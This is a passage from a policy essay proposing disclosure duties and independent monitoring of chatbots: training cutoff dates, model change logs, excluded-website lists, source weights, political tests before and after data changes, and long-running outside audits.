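Most users will never open such a form, but a few specialists can read it for them. AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 of the EU summaries within a week of the start of enforcement. For cutoffs and freezes, the chatbot can also include the notice in its answer, for example "I haven't searched for this, and my information on election law ends in January 2026". The notice should appear only when the facts could have changed and the chatbot hasn't looked them up, because people would soon ignore it if it appeared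 in every answer.

Perhaps the most awkward objection for supporters of disclosure is that their own evidence suggests curation has a limited effect on overall political content. Ceron and colleagues drew that conclusion because corpora built by different teams were similar. Curation may still change how strongly a corpus leans, since the two least curated corpora in their study, the Pile and RefinedWeb, leaned about twice as strongly on economic liberalism as Olmo 3's corpus. But the corpora also draw on different sources, so filtering may not be the cause.

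Broad averages can also hide a large change on a narrow subject. The objection therefore justifies not making developers report every spam filter, but it doesn't justify ignoring a change that removes most of the coverage of one subject.

Musser's more general complaint is that regulators fall back on transparency because they can't agree on what a system should achieve. They could agree on this for voting rules. A law could require a chatbot to give current procedures in 95% of tests, however the company had trained it, without making the company reveal any data. No such standard exists for whether a chatbot should favour a wealth tax, so disclosure is harder to replace there.

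### Cutoff dates by source and topic

Developers could publish the date of the latest material from each main type of source, as the Olmo 3 team did. This would take little work, because crawls and datasets already have dates. But a model's effective cutoff can be much earlier than these dates, so developers should also measure and publish it for a few topics, such as elections, legislation and the economy.

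Measuring costs more, because testing five topics over two years, at 200 questions per topic per month, would take 24,000 questions. Most of the expense is in writing them, and every developer could use the same set, so the cost per company would be modest.

The public should see these dates. Outsiders can check them by turning search off and asking their own questions about events with known dates. Tests done in good faith can differ by several months, so only a bigger gap, or one that recurs in several tests, would suggest that a published date is wrong.

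### A log of model and search changes

According to Metaxa and Engler, some companies already announce changes to their models, partly because researchers found that ChatGPT's answers were changing over time, but disclosure of changes to system prompts is inconsistent. A public log would give the date and type of each change: a new model, an edited prompt, a different safety filter or a new search provider. To cover freezes, it would also have to give the date when the company last refreshed each part, including the search index and any facts in the prompt, because a part left unchanged for a year would otherwise not appear in the log.

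Companies presumably keep such records already to trace faults, so the main difficulty is volume, because a big service may test many small variations at once. The duty could apply only to changes that reach, say, 5% of users for more than a day. The log should be public, but the details of safety filters could go to a regulator instead, since publishing them might help people get round the filters.

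This may be the easiest of the five duties to check. Hourly tests of word probabilities have already detected dozens of suspected changes in services for programmers, and auditors could compare the dates of such changes with the log. To check the search index, they could publish a new page and time how long a chatbot takes to find it. A delay for one page wouldn't prove that the index was frozen, because search services don't include every page, but the same delay across fifty pages on different sites would be hard to explain any other way.

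### Excluded websites, with reasons

A complete list of excluded websites could run to millions of domains. It would be more useful to require developers to list only the news outlets, campaign groups, research institutes and government sites they exclude, and to give a reason for each exclusion, such as a publisher's block, illegal content, legal risk or low quality.

Such a list would still miss what quality classifiers remove, because they discard individual pages rather than whole sites. The developer would therefore have to report how much of each site it kept. If it kept 12% of one newspaper's articles and 2% of a rival's, neither paper would appear on the list, but the first would supply six times as many articles to the training data if both had published the same number. Software can count pages before and after each filter, so this reporting would take a moderate amount of work.

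Publishing the list has a political risk as well as a legal one. Metaxa and Engler mention a warning from Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, that future laws may bar chatbots from giving information on reproductive rights. Officials with that aim could use a public list to press a developer to drop the sites of particular clinics or newspapers, or to restore a site it had excluded for good reason. It seems better to publish figures for groups of sites, tell each publisher about its own site, and let vetted researchers see the rest under confidentiality rules.

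Publishers could check some of the reasons developers give for excluding them. If a developer says a newspaper blocked its crawler, the newspaper knows whether it did, and its server records should show when the crawler last visited. A claim of "low quality" is harder to check from outside, but a researcher with access to the filter could run it on articles from several newspapers and see whether the scores match what the developer reported. Phrase-completion tests can provide only weak support for a developer's account, and copies of an excluded site's text may still be in the corpus.

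### Source weights

The developer knows how often its software repeated each group of documents, so reporting these weights would take little work. But doing so could hurt its business, and the trade-secret and propaganda objections are both strongest for this duty. A regulator should see the full weights, and vetted researchers might study them on the company's premises. The public could get rounded shares for broad groups, which would distinguish a corpus with 2% news from one with 20%.

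Outsiders have almost no way to check the reported weights by examining a model's answers. A regulator would have to compare the weights with the training software and logs, and even logs can be forged. Employees who know that a report is false are therefore an important safeguard.

The EU already has some ways to obtain this information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. An insider's messages could provide evidence of motive, which a table of weights would not contain.

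### Political tests before and after a data change

Unlike the other four duties, which cover what a company did, this one would require measuring whether those choices affected the model's answers. Developers could adapt the test that Ceron and colleagues built from voting-advice websites, which needs 516,240 answers from each model. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per answer, testing two models would cost about $1,000.

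A fair comparison is expensive because successive releases differ in more than their data. Developers could instead run the test on small models that differ only in their data. Some developers already train such models to choose their mix of sources, so the extra cost would mostly be giving each model the same brief post-training. Without that training, models often fail to answer political questions properly. Small models might not react as large ones would, but a clear shift in the small models' answers would be a good reason to test further.

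The test would have to include narrow questions about whatever the change affected. If a new filter removes most writing by tenants' groups, a test about childcare and foreign policy will miss the effect. Companies should publish the scores and keep both models available so that researchers can rerun the test. An independent body should hold back some of the questions, because a developer could train its model to do well on the published ones.

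A duty to test data changes would make more sense if it covered only changes that exceed a set size or remove a large share of the text on a political topic. Testing every change would be excessive. Companies would have to publish how much the model's answers shifted, but the law need not require them to reverse the shift.

### Permanent monitoring from outside

Metaxa and Engler propose an approach that doesn't depend on what companies reveal. Researchers would build permanent systems that put the same questions to many chatbots every day or week and keep the answers. They argue that one-off audits aren't enough because chatbots change often, run inside larger software systems and adapt to each user, and many of their answers disappear. Researchers can't go back and put new questions to last year's ChatGPT.

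Their model is the long-running survey that social scientists use to follow the same families or workers for decades. They also draw on experience with social media companies, whose commitment to working with outside researchers they call "intermittent and half-hearted".

Reliable monitoring takes many requests. Metaxa and Engler's preliminary work suggests repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Their AI Watchman project uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages, so one round would take between 46,815 and 78,025 requests for each model. With 20 repeats, covering five models in three languages would take 936,300 requests a week. Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies for cheaper access, and universities and foundations for shared infrastructure. They also want public money, and a legal "safe harbor" in case companies sue the researchers who study them.

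Monitoring and disclosure would reveal different things:

| Event | What monitors would learn | What readers of the disclosures would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals about abortion rise for a week | When they rose and by how much | What the company changed that week, if it logged the change |
| A developer leaves a newspaper out of every model from the start | Probably nothing, because the answers never change | That the newspaper is missing, and the stated reason |
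| A new quality filter tilts answers about rent | That answers moved, but not which change moved them | That the filter exists, but not the tilt unless the company tested for it |
| A company publishes a false cutoff date | That the model knows about later events | Only the false date |

Monitoring would also remain possible if courts struck down disclosure laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling for xAI could threaten transparency laws well beyond California, although supporters of the California law think xAI will probably lose.

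Monitoring has gaps too. A system that counts refusals can miss an answer that leaves out the main criticism of a minister. Dai and colleagues list better detection of such cases, along with more languages, as future work. Chatbots that remember their users are even harder to monitor, because tests that always start with a blank account won't show what ChatGPT tells someone after two years of conversations about gun rights. A change log wouldn't show that either, so researchers would need volunteers to share their chats.

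A change log would be especially useful for helping monitors avoid false alarms. AI Watchman covers 421 topics. If monitors compared every topic week by week for a year, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, they could expect about 1,100 false alarms. A stricter test would reduce that number but miss more real changes. If a log listed four major changes that year, monitors could test those four dates first and expect about 84 false alarms. They would still need to watch the other weeks, because a company might leave a change out of the log.
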